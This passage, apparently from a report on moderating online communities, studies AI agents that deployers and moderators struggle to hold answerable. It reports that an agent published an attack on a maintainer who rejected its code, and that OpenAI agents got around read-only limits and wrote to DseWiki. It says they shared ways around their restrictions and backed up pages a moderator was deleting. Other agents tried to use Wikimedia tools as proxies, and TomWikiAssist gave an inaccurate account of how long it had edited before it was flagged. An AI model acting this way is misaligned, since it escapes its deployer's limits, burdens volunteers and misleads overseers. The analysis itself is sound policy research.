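The proposal, the rejection, the attack, the apology and the timing of the account's activity are all on public record. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That pattern is strong evidence of automation, but the operator could have sent the agent an instruction at any point during those hours.

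The claim that nobody ordered the attack rests on the operator's word. Their statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing a "not". The SOUL.md file closely matches a version that the agent had posted, but this is weak confirmation because the operator could publish on the agent's blog. It is also unclear who wrote the file's combative lines, since the agent could edit the file and the operator said they didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) argues that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) includes the word "allegedly" in its title for the incident.

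Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The long run of activity and the apology fit the first explanation, but an operator who had ordered the attack would have had good reason to deny it.

The rejection blocked one piece of code and left the account free to post. It also gave the agent the rule, and the apology suggests that the rule or the criticism that followed had some influence on what the model wrote. But the agent took its proposals to other projects, where maintainers had to deal with them from scratch. Its account stopped posting only after the operator came forward and Shambaugh asked them to shut it down.

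### Retaliation against moderators

People retaliate against moderators too. Someone who has lost a post or an account may send abuse, make threats or publish a moderator's personal details. MJ Rathbun's attack had similar content but took much less human effort. A person has to spend an evening researching and writing 1,100 words about a stranger, and may suffer for it if others recognise the author. The agent produced its attack within hours while its operator stayed anonymous, and one person could run a hundred such agents, each targeting a different moderator.

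In one respect, the attack was less frightening than one by a human. Shambaugh already knew that an agent had written the post, so he didn't take it as a sign that an obsessed stranger might hurt him. He also understood the software and had time to publish a reply. A moderator who thought a person had written the post, or who didn't have time to reply, would have been worse off.

One case isn't enough to tell how common such attacks are. Matias (2026), who ran the r/science experiment, wrote in November that people had long used bots for harassment and that he expected agents to make it more common, on purpose and by accident. He was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples.

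## Ban evasion and the cost of a new account

A ban stops one account from posting, but on most sites its owner can open another in a few minutes. Ban evasion means returning to a community under another account after a ban. People also have several accounts for other reasons. A sockpuppet is an extra account whose owner hides the connection to their other account, for example to back themselves up in an argument. A legitimate second account is one whose owner discloses the connection, such as an editor's separate account for running a bot. Someone who isn't banned may also make a fresh start by giving up an old account and opening a new one, perhaps to escape a harasser.

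| | Is the owner under a ban? | Are both accounts in use at once? | Does the owner hide the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban evasion | Yes | Usually not | Usually |
| Sockpuppet | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Legitimate second account | No | Yes | No |
| Fresh start | No | No | Often |

Ban evasion differs from a fresh start only in that the user was banned. The two can look identical from outside, since both involve a new account whose owner doesn't mention the old one.

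With AI agents, it also matters what the ban covers. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that after Wikipedia's editors blocked the agent TomWikiAssist, it complained about them on a blog and on Moltbook, though it called the block "fair". The complaints weren't ban evasion, because they were made away from Wikipedia. If the operator had opened a new Wikipedia account for the same agent, that would have been ban evasion. It is less clear whether sending a different agent, with another model and persona, would count. A ban on the account or the agent arguably allows this, but a ban on the operator doesn't.

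People can run several accounts without bad intent. In *An Army of Me* (2017), Kumar, Cheng and colleagues studied discussion forums and used "sockpuppetry" for any case of one person running several accounts together. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022), summarise that paper's main finding as a division between pretenders, who have malicious aims, and non-pretenders, who operate in full view of the community. Under this division, an operator who openly runs five agents is a non-pretender, while one whose five agents pose as strangers and agree with each other is a pretender.

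### Ban evaders on Wikipedia

Wikipedia records groups of accounts that its editors have found to belong to one person or organisation. Niverthi and colleagues used these records for the first data-driven study of ban evasion, because Wikipedia has no list of ban evaders. In March 2021 there were 19,395 groups, or 18,707 after the researchers merged those that overlapped.

Within each group, the researchers paired a banned account with the account that replaced it. If someone loses account A in March, then opens B in April and C in May, A is paired only with B, because B is the first account opened after A's ban and A's ban is the last one before B opened. This produced 32,661 pairs. They kept only the first pair from each group so that a few persistent people wouldn't dominate the results, which left 8,551.

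The original accounts of people who later evaded bans had lasted a median of 18 days and made 15 edits before being banned, compared with 4 hours and 3 edits for banned accounts with no record of sockpuppetry. Future evaders also edited more pages, swore less and had fewer offensive usernames. Many of the other accounts probably belonged to passing vandals, who had little reason to come back.

Half of the evaders opened the new account within about five days of the ban, although some waited much longer. The new accounts lasted a median of three and a half days and made 6 edits. Evaders tended to return to the same articles. The researchers divided the number of pages that both accounts edited by the number that either edited. This ratio averaged 0.12 for an evader's two accounts and 0.0001 for the old account paired with an unrelated banned one.

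In 32% of the pairs, the new account lasted longer than the old one. These more successful evaders chose usernames less like their old ones and swore less than before. But they returned to their old pages slightly more than the unsuccessful evaders did, so changing their usernames and language seems to have protected them better than changing topics.

The researchers then trained simple statistical models to recognise evaders at three points. The score in the table is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen evader above a randomly chosen non-evader, so guessing would score 0.5.

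| Question | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Will the owner of this banned account come back? | The banned account's history | 0.78 |
| Is this new account evading a ban? | Its first three edits, compared with a banned account | 0.85 |
| Is this misbehaving account evading a ban? | Its history, compared with a banned account | 0.90 |

Another model was given each evader's new account and had to pick out the old one from about 50 recently banned accounts. The old account was among its top five choices 99% of the time. This is useful to an investigator who already knows that someone is evading a ban, but the test always included the old account in the list.

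A score of 0.85 doesn't make it safe to ban newcomers automatically. Suppose 100 of 10,000 new accounts are evading bans, and a model catches 70 of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the other 9,900. It would flag 1,485 innocent newcomers, about 21 for every evader it caught. Niverthi and colleagues advise moderators not to punish anyone on suspicion alone, and to use such tools only in egregious cases and alongside human judgement.

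### Evaders whom nobody caught

The study includes only evaders whom Wikipedia's editors caught. Niverthi and colleagues cite a 2020 figure from Reddit that moderators there identify only 10% of ban evaders. The true share may be even lower, because Reddit can count only the evaders it knows about. Wikipedia's investigators may do better because they can sometimes check IP addresses, which subreddit moderators can't see, but they surely miss some evaders.

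Evaders who were never caught probably affect the results. Editors often notice an evader because a new account edits the same articles in the same style as the old one. The evaders they miss are therefore likely to resemble their old accounts less, and the models would do worse on them. Some of the supposed non-evaders may also have come back unnoticed, which would make the comparison between the two groups less clear.

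The study also left out people who returned after a ban and behaved well, because it only included cases where the new account was malicious too. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate how often banned people who return cause trouble again.

AI agents may be harder to match to their old accounts by style. An operator can change how an agent writes by editing its persona file, as Wilson and colleagues showed in an experiment. Unrelated agents that run on the same model may also write alike, so moderators could mistake one operator's agent for another's. An agent's choice of articles should be a better clue, because an operator who wants to promote a company has to return to the pages where the company's name belongs.

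### Why free accounts are costly for newcomers

Even a perfect record of each account's behaviour is of little use if people can freely replace their accounts, because someone with a bad reputation can return as a stranger. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem using game theory. Established members can't tell an honest newcomer from a cheat with a new name. They can protect themselves by treating all newcomers badly for a while, which the paper calls making newcomers "pay their dues".

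Suppose a person gains 5 units of satisfaction from breaking a rule, and moderators always respond with a ban. If the person can replace the account without any loss, they keep the 5 units and can break the rule again. If every newcomer must first accept a loss of 10 units, such as a month without being able to post, breaking the rule and replacing the account leaves the person 5 units worse off, so they do better by following the rule.

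If opening an account imposes a burden of 10, honest newcomers bear it too. If 95 of every 100 newcomers are honest, they bear a total of 950 to deter the other five. This is worthwhile only if the violations it prevents would have done more than 950 in harm. Anyone who expects a benefit of less than 10 from joining will also stay away, including a reader who only wanted to correct one date.

How much a new account must cost to deter violations depends on how well moderators enforce the rules. If each violation gains a user 5 and replacing a banned account costs 10, a user who is caught half the time breaks even. If the user can commit six violations before anyone notices, they gain 30, and a cost of 10 no longer deters them. A community with weak enforcement must therefore treat its newcomers worse to deter violations equally well.

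Friedman and Resnick modelled a large population of players who meet at random, stay for a limited time, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that, under these assumptions, no equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from alone) sustains significantly more cooperation than the one in which newcomers pay dues. The mistakes matter because, without them, members could trust every stranger under the threat that a single violation would end cooperation for everyone. In a large community where people make mistakes, somebody would soon trigger that collapse by accident.

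Many communities require new accounts to wait or contribute before they get full privileges. On the English Wikipedia, an account normally has to be four days old and have made ten edits before it can edit articles that administrators have partly locked. Even small obstacles can deter newcomers, because most are barely committed. According to the course notes *Newcomers and Hazing*, 60% of registered Wikipedia editors never edit again after their first 24 hours.

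The same notes describe an experiment that suggests dues might have a benefit. Students who went through something painful together, such as holding their hands in ice water, felt closer to one another and cooperated more in a game afterwards. But waiting alone for an account to become active isn't much like sharing an ordeal, so the benefit may not carry over.

### Why waiting deters operators less

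A waiting period deters people mainly because they want to take part right away. Half of Wikipedia's known evaders returned within five days, so a month's wait would have been an obstacle for many of them. An operator of AI agents can avoid most of this delay by having many accounts wait at the same time.

If a month's wait is a loss of 10 and each violation is a gain of 5, someone who opens a new account after each ban and breaks the rules 30 times gains 150 but loses 300 to waiting, for a net loss of 150. An operator who opens 30 accounts on the same day waits only once. If each account commits one violation before its ban, the operator gains 150 and loses 10 to waiting, for a net gain of 140.

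The operator can also stagger the accounts. If software opens one every day, then after the first month another becomes usable each day. Even if moderators banned every account on the day it started posting, the operator would have a new one the next day. Spammers stockpiled accounts long before language models, but someone had to keep track of the accounts and make them look active. An agent can do this with little human effort.

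Other entry requirements also cost an operator with 100 accounts different amounts:

| Requirement for each account | One person, one account | One operator, 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 30 days | A month without posting | The same month, once |
| Pay $10 | $10 | $1,000 |
| Make 20 acceptable edits | Several hours of work | Computing costs, and perhaps 67 hours of review by volunteers |
| Prove that a different person owns it | One check | The cooperation of 100 people |

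The requirement in the third row is the most awkward for moderators. If each edit takes a volunteer two minutes to review, the community takes on much of the effort that the requirement was meant to demand of newcomers. If nobody reviews the edits, the requirement hardly deters anyone who can generate them automatically, as the campaign on r/news generated its comments.

### DseWiki

In the spring of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI began using DseWiki, a German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit, as a message board. The site is 25 years old and had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) reconstructs what happened from the site's public edit history.

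The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking up information online. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to write to it and made their first successful edit to DseWiki on 24 May. At first they posted lists of useful links. From 16 June they wrote to each other directly, shared answers and discussed how to get around their restrictions. They made more than 15,000 edits, and about half the names they signed with suggested a connection to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters article by Seetharaman and Satter that first reported the story.

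In June the site's moderator began deleting the pages. On 19 June an agent noticed, made a backup page that it expected to last longer, and told the others where to look.

The moderator was deleting pages and the agents were trying to preserve them, so this wasn't strictly ban evasion. But it shows that agents can respond to a moderator while the deletions are still under way and pass the response on to others. It doesn't show why they did so, because Von Arx and colleagues could read the agents' posts but not the reasoning that OpenAI's systems had recorded. An agent might back up a page because it needs the page for its task, without meaning to defy the moderator, but the moderator has the same extra work either way.

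The deletions didn't stop the agents. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened. The timing supports this, but the agents could also have stopped because their tasks ended on schedule.

OpenAI acknowledges that "our agents wrote to several internet sites" in a statement that Engadget prints in full in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company describes the "wiki incident" as misalignment, meaning that the agents did something their developer didn't intend, and says it was similar to cases it had already disclosed. The statement doesn't mention the moderator or explain why the edits stopped. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that it also omits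 when the company learned of the incident.

A waiting period for new accounts might have worked unusually well on DseWiki. The agents in one recorded task had about 16 minutes for the first question and about a minute for later ones, so a newly arrived agent could not have waited a day for its account to become usable. Agents could still have used accounts opened by earlier agents, if they had a way to pass on the passwords. The rule would have inconvenienced very few honest newcomers, since almost nobody else was editing the site. On a busy wiki, the same rule would turn away many people who had come to make a single correction.

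But agents that can't write to one site can try others. Researchers soon found similar activity on at least 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The Wikimedia Foundation has also reported edits by OpenAI's agents on its wikis (TechSpot, *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis*).

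### Ways to make accounts harder to replace

Several proposals would make accounts scarce without making every newcomer wait, but each keeps out some honest people or requires them to reveal something about themselves.

**Proof of personhood** lets someone show that they are a distinct human being, ideally without revealing which one. The evidence might be a face or eye scan, a government document, or attendance at an in-person meeting. A site can then allow one account per person. Requiring such proof excludes people who lack the right documents, can't travel to a meeting or don't want a company to scan their bodies. It also excludes openly declared agents unless the site gives them another way in.

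How much privacy people lose depends on what the site learns about them. If a person has to use the same identifier everywhere, anyone who obtains the records can connect their posts on a medical support forum with their posts under their real name. Friedman and Resnick described a less intrusive version that uses encryption to give each person a free pseudonym they can't replace, without revealing who they are. A ban would then last even though no one knew the banned person's identity.

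If pseudonyms were irreplaceable, a mistaken ban would last too. The moderators of r/AskHistorians have banned real people they took for bots, and those people can currently open another account if an appeal fails. They would lose that option, and a person hiding from a harasser couldn't make a fresh start. Some communities have strong reasons to avoid identity checks altogether. Niverthi and colleagues note that Wikipedia doesn't require personal details because exposure could threaten some contributors' "well-being, careers, or even personal safety".

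Proof of personhood also shows only that a person exists, not that they write the posts. Someone can pass the check and hand the account to an agent, or sell it. An operator who wants 100 accounts would then need 100 willing people, which would cost $2,000 if each wanted $20.

Reddit now asks accounts that it suspects of being bots to confirm that a person is behind them. Because Reddit checks only suspected accounts, most members lose no privacy. People whose behaviour happens to look automated still have to complete the check, and anyone who can't or won't is in the same position as a bot. The check is also weaker protection than a limit of one account per person, because one operator could confirm 88 accounts in turn unless the check records which accounts belong to the same person.

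A community can require an existing member to vouch for each newcomer and to lose some standing if the newcomer misbehaves. Newcomers don't have to show identity documents, but the records show who knows whom, and people with no friends in the community can't join. This would be a serious loss for a support forum, where many people arrive because they have nobody else to ask. Agents can also vouch for each other. If every member may admit one newcomer a month, a single concealed agent could become 1,024 accounts in ten months, though once moderators had caught one, the chain of vouching would help them find the rest.

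**Deposits.** A newcomer pays a sum that the community returns after a period of good behaviour. This improves on an entry fee because, in the earlier example, a rule-breaker would forfeit the full 10 but an honest newcomer would normally get it back. A deposit still excludes people who can't spare the money or can't pay online, and $10 is a much larger sum in some countries than in others. Most payment methods also reveal the payer's name to somebody. A wrongly banned member loses money as well as an account, and a community that keeps forfeited deposits has a financial reason to ban people.

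Unlike a waiting period, a deposit adds a cost for every additional account. If the deposit is $10, an operator with 100 accounts ties up $1,000 and loses $10 with every ban. But if each account earns $50 from spam before moderators find it, the operator still makes $40 per account after losing the deposit.

A site can require every agent's account to be registered to the agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it, and apply a ban to all of that operator's agents. Opening another account for an agent then wouldn't get around the ban, and ordinary members wouldn't have to prove anything. The site could keep the operator's name private and show members only that two agents have the same operator. But this would still exclude some operators with good reasons for staying anonymous, such as someone whose agent posts news that their government censors.

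Registration has to be more than a name that an agent gives itself. Anyone could have signed an edit on DseWiki as "OpenAIResearcher", and it took server logs and eventually OpenAI's own statement to establish the connection to OpenAI. An operator can also avoid registration by opening an ordinary account and letting the agent pose as a person, so the site still has to check its human members.

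## Who answers for an agent's account

Attribution means finding out who runs an account. Responsibility is the duty to repair what the account has done, for example by undoing bad edits, and control is the ability to stop the account or change what it does. A register of operators helps with attribution by giving a site someone to contact, but that person may refuse to repair the damage or be unable to stop the agent.

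One person is usually responsible for an ordinary member's account, but responsibility for an agent's account can fall to its operator, the developer of its model or the platform that hosts its posts.

| Party | Attribution | Responsibility | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knows who runs the agent, but may not say | Has to repair the damage under Wikipedia's bot rules | Can normally stop the agent everywhere |
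| Model developer | May have customer records, if the agent uses a model on the developer's servers | Usually has no duties under a community's rules | Can cut off access to its own model |
| Hosting platform | Can see internet addresses and login details | Its volunteers often do the repairs anyway | Can block the account on its own site |

The anonymous operator of the agent MJ Rathbun could stop it at any time, but the maintainers it troubled didn't know whom to ask. On DseWiki, OpenAI was both developer and operator, but the site's moderator handled the deletions.

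Technical evidence often identifies the wrong party. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, 98.5% of the suspected agent edits on DseWiki came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, which rents out computers. An Azure address identifies the owner of the computer but not the customer using it. OpenAI eventually settled the question of who was responsible by admitting that the agents were its own.

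A site can block an account without knowing who runs it, so control doesn't require attribution. Getting someone to repair the damage usually does.

### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia makes a human editor answer for every automated account. Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in 2024, describes bots as making automated changes that need no further human decisions after launch. An operator goes through these steps:

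1. Open a separate account for the bot, with a name that shows it is automated.
2. Identify the operator's own Wikipedia account prominently on the bot's user page. The operator remains responsible for the bot's edits and must repair any damage from a malfunction.
3. State precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run and how fast, and whether a person will assist it.
4. Ask for approval in public. Other editors comment, and the Bot Approvals Group, a set of technically experienced editors, decides whether the task is harmless, useful and supported by the community.
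5. Run a short trial under supervision, reviewing the edits and fixing any mistakes.
6. Receive the bot flag, a setting that lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes.
7. Respond to complaints. If the bot malfunctions or goes beyond its task, an administrator can block it. The block can have no end date, so the bot stays off until the operator has fixed the fault or obtained approval.

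A completely new task usually requires a new request. The procedure suits a script that does one job, such as archiving old discussions, but several of its assumptions fail for an agent that picks its own tasks and edits at a human pace.

| Step | What it assumes | Whether this holds for such an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Automated edits are separate from the operator's own | Yes |
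| Named operator | The operator knows what the bot does and can explain it | Not if nobody reviews the edits |
| Stated task | The operator can describe the work in advance | No |
| Approval | Editors can judge the task before it starts | Only if the operator limits the agent to a stated task |
| Trial | Later edits will resemble the trial edits | Not if the agent changes subject or model |
| Flag | Approved edits need little individual review | No |
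| Blocking | The operator can find and fix the fault | Sometimes, but the fix is harder to verify |

The stated task causes the most trouble, because an operator who tells an agent to add whatever is missing from Wikipedia gives the approvals group nothing definite to assess. Wikipedia's bot policy normally forbids unsupervised bots even to correct spelling, because software can mistake an intentional spelling for an error. A language model would handle spelling better than older scripts, so editors might reasonably approve it for that task, but choosing a subject and writing an article about it takes much more judgement.

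A trial is informative only if the bot keeps doing the same thing. If a script makes no mistakes in 50 trial edits, its error rate on later edits of the same kind is probably below 6%. An agent that spent its trial adding citations to articles on rivers and then started writing about vaccines would have no such record for the new work. Its operator could also switch it to another model, and the policy lets operators make small changes without approval. Changing the model name in a settings file may look like a small change, but it could affect every later edit.

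The policy's speed limits don't help much either. It normally allows up to 20 edits a minute, or 28,800 a day, and it requires approval for creating pages on a large scale, which editors have loosely taken to mean more than 25 or 50. An agent that writes one article a day is far below both limits. According to The Wikipedian, some editors argued on the Village Pump, a Wikipedia discussion page, that the existing rule on "bot-like editing" already covered agents, while others replied that an agent could edit slowly enough to escape notice. The policy's description of a bot doesn't mention speed, so a slow agent without approval still breaks the rules, though it is harder to find.

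### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles, including one on Long Bets, a project that records wagers about the future. The Wikipedian judged that article good enough to pass a casual review but not an expert one.

Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) names SecretSpectre as the editor who first noticed it. When questioned, the agent said it was an AI. It was built on Anthropic's model Claude and ran in OpenClaw. It added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and that "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its additions.

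The agent had never applied for bot approval and later said this was because the process was slow. Ilyas Lebleu, of the AI clean-up project, blocked the account as an unapproved bot. Editors also tried to halt the agent by posting text meant to trigger its model's safety features, with mixed results.

Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page, where editors discuss an account's conduct. Lebleu returned there within a week to ask what the agent was for and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. In *The Interrogation*, a post on its own blog, TomWikiAssist (2026) wrote that its operator, Bryan, had set a general direction and that it had chosen the articles itself. According to the post, nobody had reviewed the edits before they went live, and Bryan found out about them "the same way the editors did".

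The agent then complained about the editors on its talk page. It wrote that one of them had called it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and that the attempt to halt it was harassment. It also described the requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual. The agent was blocked from filing the complaint on the noticeboard where Wikipedia handles conduct disputes, so it asked an uninvolved editor to consider filing it. Administrators responded by removing its access to the talk page.

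The agent published *The Interrogation* on 12 March, after following its own rule of waiting 48 hours to calm down, according to Malwarebytes. In the post, the agent accepts the block but objects that editors asked about its identity and barely discussed its edits. The post omits the complaint. The agent also posted on Moltbook about the attempt to halt it.

The agent's account is unreliable on at least one point. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) quotes the agent as writing that it had "been editing for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but by the Wikipedian's dates it had been editing for a few days at most.

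The operator, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial modelling company. He told 404 Media, as quoted by Gizmodo, that "a bunch of important stuff" was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the block an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who ran the agent. He also said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, so the blog post is weak evidence that an agent will retaliate without prompting. Jacobs and the agent agree that it chose its own articles, but nobody else can confirm this.

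### When an agent names its operator

According to The Wikipedian, the agent gave Jacobs's full name on its talk page without being asked, before he spoke to reporters under his own name. Wikipedia strictly forbids outing, which means revealing another editor's real identity. The rule assumes that a person makes the disclosure and can answer for it. It is unclear whether Jacobs outed himself through his software, or whether anyone broke the rule.

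The name might also have been wrong. A language model can invent a name, and an operator could instruct an agent to give somebody else's. Editors who believed a wrong name would blame a stranger, but checking it meant looking further into someone's private life. One editor asked for Bryan's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, which the agent declined to give. The editor also emailed the account to ask, "Is this Bryan?", but the agent didn't reply.

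Wikipedia's bot policy avoids this problem because it requires operators to disclose their Wikipedia account, not their legal name. If Jacobs had linked the agent to an account under a pseudonym, editors could have questioned him and asked him to clean up without learning who he was. Under the policy, operators also shouldn't use the bot account to answer messages about the bot. Here the agent answered nearly everything, so editors were discussing responsibility for the agent's conduct with the agent itself.

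The agent's promise to take responsibility had little practical value because, after the block, it couldn't correct articles and other editors had to make any repairs.

On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had edited a range of articles, ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. The account stopped editing and administrators blocked it, but The Wikipedian names no operator whom they could have asked to repair its edits.

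### Operators who thought themselves exempt

Even operators whom moderators can reach may not accept that the rules apply to them. Libera.Chat is a volunteer-run chat network used mainly by free software projects. Its policies forbid bots from joining a channel, or chat room, without permission from the people who run it. But agents using OpenClaw or similar software called Hermes kept turning up. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that several operators had emailed to suggest that the policy didn't cover their software, so staff didn't put the problem down to ignorance.

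Two other rules deal specifically with agents. One tells staff to assume that a language model may take any action its software allows, at any time and for no good reason. The other lets staff ban any software that is prone to breaking the rules when badly configured. An operator therefore can't defend an agent by pointing out that it has behaved well so far, or that its instructions tell it to stay in one channel, if the software would let it leave. The meeting reaffirmed that staff should ban agent software that could "wander", even in theory.

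This approach saves staff from judging each operator's intentions, but it excludes careful operators along with careless ones. Someone who runs an agent in their own channel with well-written instructions still has to use different software or set up a technical block that keeps the agent out of other channels.

Members at the meeting considered naming OpenClaw and Hermes in the policy but decided against it because they believed that operators, and the agents themselves, would conclude that anything not listed was allowed. They agreed instead to clarify the network's FAQ and to reconsider the policy in January 2027. They also leaned towards requiring bots that post AI-written messages to use "bot mode", which labels every message, but postponed that decision. Some worried about adopting a rule that staff would enforce only weakly.

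Operators talk about oversight among themselves. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) analysed 698 Reddit threads from r/openclaw, where people discuss running agents, and r/moltbook, where they discuss the agents' forum. The threads came from roughly the first week of both subreddits, ending on 6 February 2026. Software sorted them into three topics by the words they used, and one analyst labelled each topic.

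| Topic label | r/openclaw (350 threads) | r/moltbook (348 threads) |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and oversight | 55% | 20% |
| Delegating tasks | 35% | 1% |
| Reliability and risk of failure | 11% | 79% |

The two subreddits clearly discussed different things, but the labels are rough. Shi and DiFranzo describe r/moltbook as mainly concerned with identity and trust, a theme that is hard to distinguish from reliability. Some of the people posting may also never have run an agent.

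On r/openclaw, control meant permissions, spending limits and ways to undo mistakes. These protect the operator from an agent that deletes files or runs up a bill. They do less for a community, whose problem may be an agent that does exactly what its operator wants, as when Jacobs's agent wrote the new Wikipedia articles he wanted. On r/moltbook, people asked how far to trust what an agent wrote and who was responsible for it, which were closer to the questions Wikipedia's editors had.

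### OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites

The Wikimedia Foundation had to investigate agents that no operator had declared. It searched its own records after reports about OpenAI's agents on other websites. It published the findings on 5 October 2026 in a statement by Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length.

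It describes unapproved edits that agents made to Wikimedia's wikis, almost all tests in "sandbox" areas meant for practice. None were on pages that general readers would see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation believes these were "potentially malicious" attempts to use the tool as a proxy to fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts, and to use it as a proxy. Other agents left notes there about their tasks, but the foundation found no sign that they were coordinating.

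Wikipedia requires bots to disclose what they are and get approval, and the statement says that "none of those approvals were sought". This matters more for the citation tool than for the sandbox, because English Wikipedia's policy lets operators test a bot in a sandbox without approval if they make very few edits. Some of the test edits might therefore have been acceptable from a declared operator.

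The agents also made millions of requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search Wikimedia's database of facts. The foundation said this traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage" in May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

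These findings differ in certainty. The edits and requests are in the foundation's records, and it has published a list of the edits. The foundation only "believes" that OpenAI operated the agents, and it says even less about what caused the outage. News reports often left out the uncertainty about who operated the agents. For example, Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, wrote that the team had "discovered" activity by OpenAI agents. OpenAI didn't respond when Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, asked for comment. The company had acknowledged the agents on DseWiki as its own a month earlier, which makes the foundation's attribution more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

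Deckelmann said that investigating and attributing the activity had been difficult and taken a lot of effort. OpenAI has better evidence because it keeps records of what its agents do, but searching them is expensive. Bot Mutiny reports that the company was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A wiki with one volunteer moderator can't investigate on either scale. The foundation asked AI companies, at a minimum, to make their agents easy for non-profit sites to identify, so that each site can choose how to deal with them.

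### How strictly operators should answer

A strict rule would make operators repair any damage their agents cause, whether or not they ordered it or could have foreseen it. Wikipedia applies such a rule to damage from malfunctioning bots. Its main advantage is that volunteers don't have to prove what an operator intended. Nobody could establish whether MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh, but a strict rule would have required the operator to take the post down either way. Jacobs couldn't have excused himself by saying he hadn't read the edits.

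Operators can often prevent harm in less time than volunteers need to repair it. Suppose an agent drafts 30 edits. Its operator could check them all before publication in an hour, at two minutes each, while volunteers who had to investigate all 30 afterwards, at ten minutes each, would need five hours.

A strict rule requiring legal names could reduce anonymity, whereas Wikipedia has been moving to protect it. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by Wikipedia's volunteers, reported that from 4 November 2025 only administrators and a few other users on the English Wikipedia would be able to see the IP addresses of people editing without an account. Even they may not publicly connect one of these editors to an address when explaining a block, according to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*. An operator known only by a pseudonym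 can still answer questions, undo edits and switch off an agent, but making that person pay for an outage would be much harder.

Another objection is that a strict rule does nothing about operators nobody can find, and may punish the others for being open. Jacobs received press attention because his agent disclosed what it was and named him, while HermeneuticMind's operator, as far as anyone has reported, lost only an account. Wikipedia's policy partly deals with this by letting any administrator immediately block an unapproved bot, so an agent without an answerable operator can't stay once someone notices it. But an operator gains by coming forward only if the community is willing to approve some agents.

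Operators can foresee the range of things an agent might do because they decide which tools and accounts it has, and Libera.Chat's rule relies on this. The hardest objection is that people who run an agent as a hobby can't foresee everything it might do. MJ Rathbun's instructions looked ordinary, and OpenAI, with far more staff and money, failed to keep its own agents off DseWiki. But Jacobs could let his agent write drafts and keep the power to publish for himself without predicting which articles it would choose.

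The case for holding operators strictly answerable is strong when the remedy is stopping the agent, undoing its work and answering questions about it, and weaker when the remedy is unlimited damages. If an agent makes 100 bad edits and each takes ten minutes to undo, repairing them all would take the operator about 17 hours. That burden is in proportion to the damage and no worse than leaving the work to volunteers. Making the same person pay for every loss from a server outage could ruin them over a setting that thousands of others had used without trouble.

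If the same fault appears in agents belonging to many operators, the cause is more likely to be the model or agent software, which no single operator can fix. Developers would then have to share responsibility. Greig reports that senators from both parties had recently raised the idea of making AI companies liable for damage by their agents. The objection about small operators doesn't apply when a developer runs the agents itself, as OpenAI did on DseWiki. Greig also quotes an interview from the day of Wikimedia's statement, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that AI's benefits were worth "some bad things happening". The foundation complained that other people, including small organisations, were bearing the harm.

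## AI systems that enforce a community's rules

Moderators who can't find an agent's operator can still remove its posts, but a person or a program has to read them first. Software has done part of this work for years. In the 24 subreddits whose logs *The Gray Area* analysed, bots made 44% of the decisions to remove or approve content. Those logs end with ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI moderators can attempt judgements that the older bots couldn't, so communities now have to decide how much moderation to hand over to them.

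A community can delegate four powers to software:

| Power | What the software determines | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a queue | Which posts moderators see first | A harmful post stays up longer |
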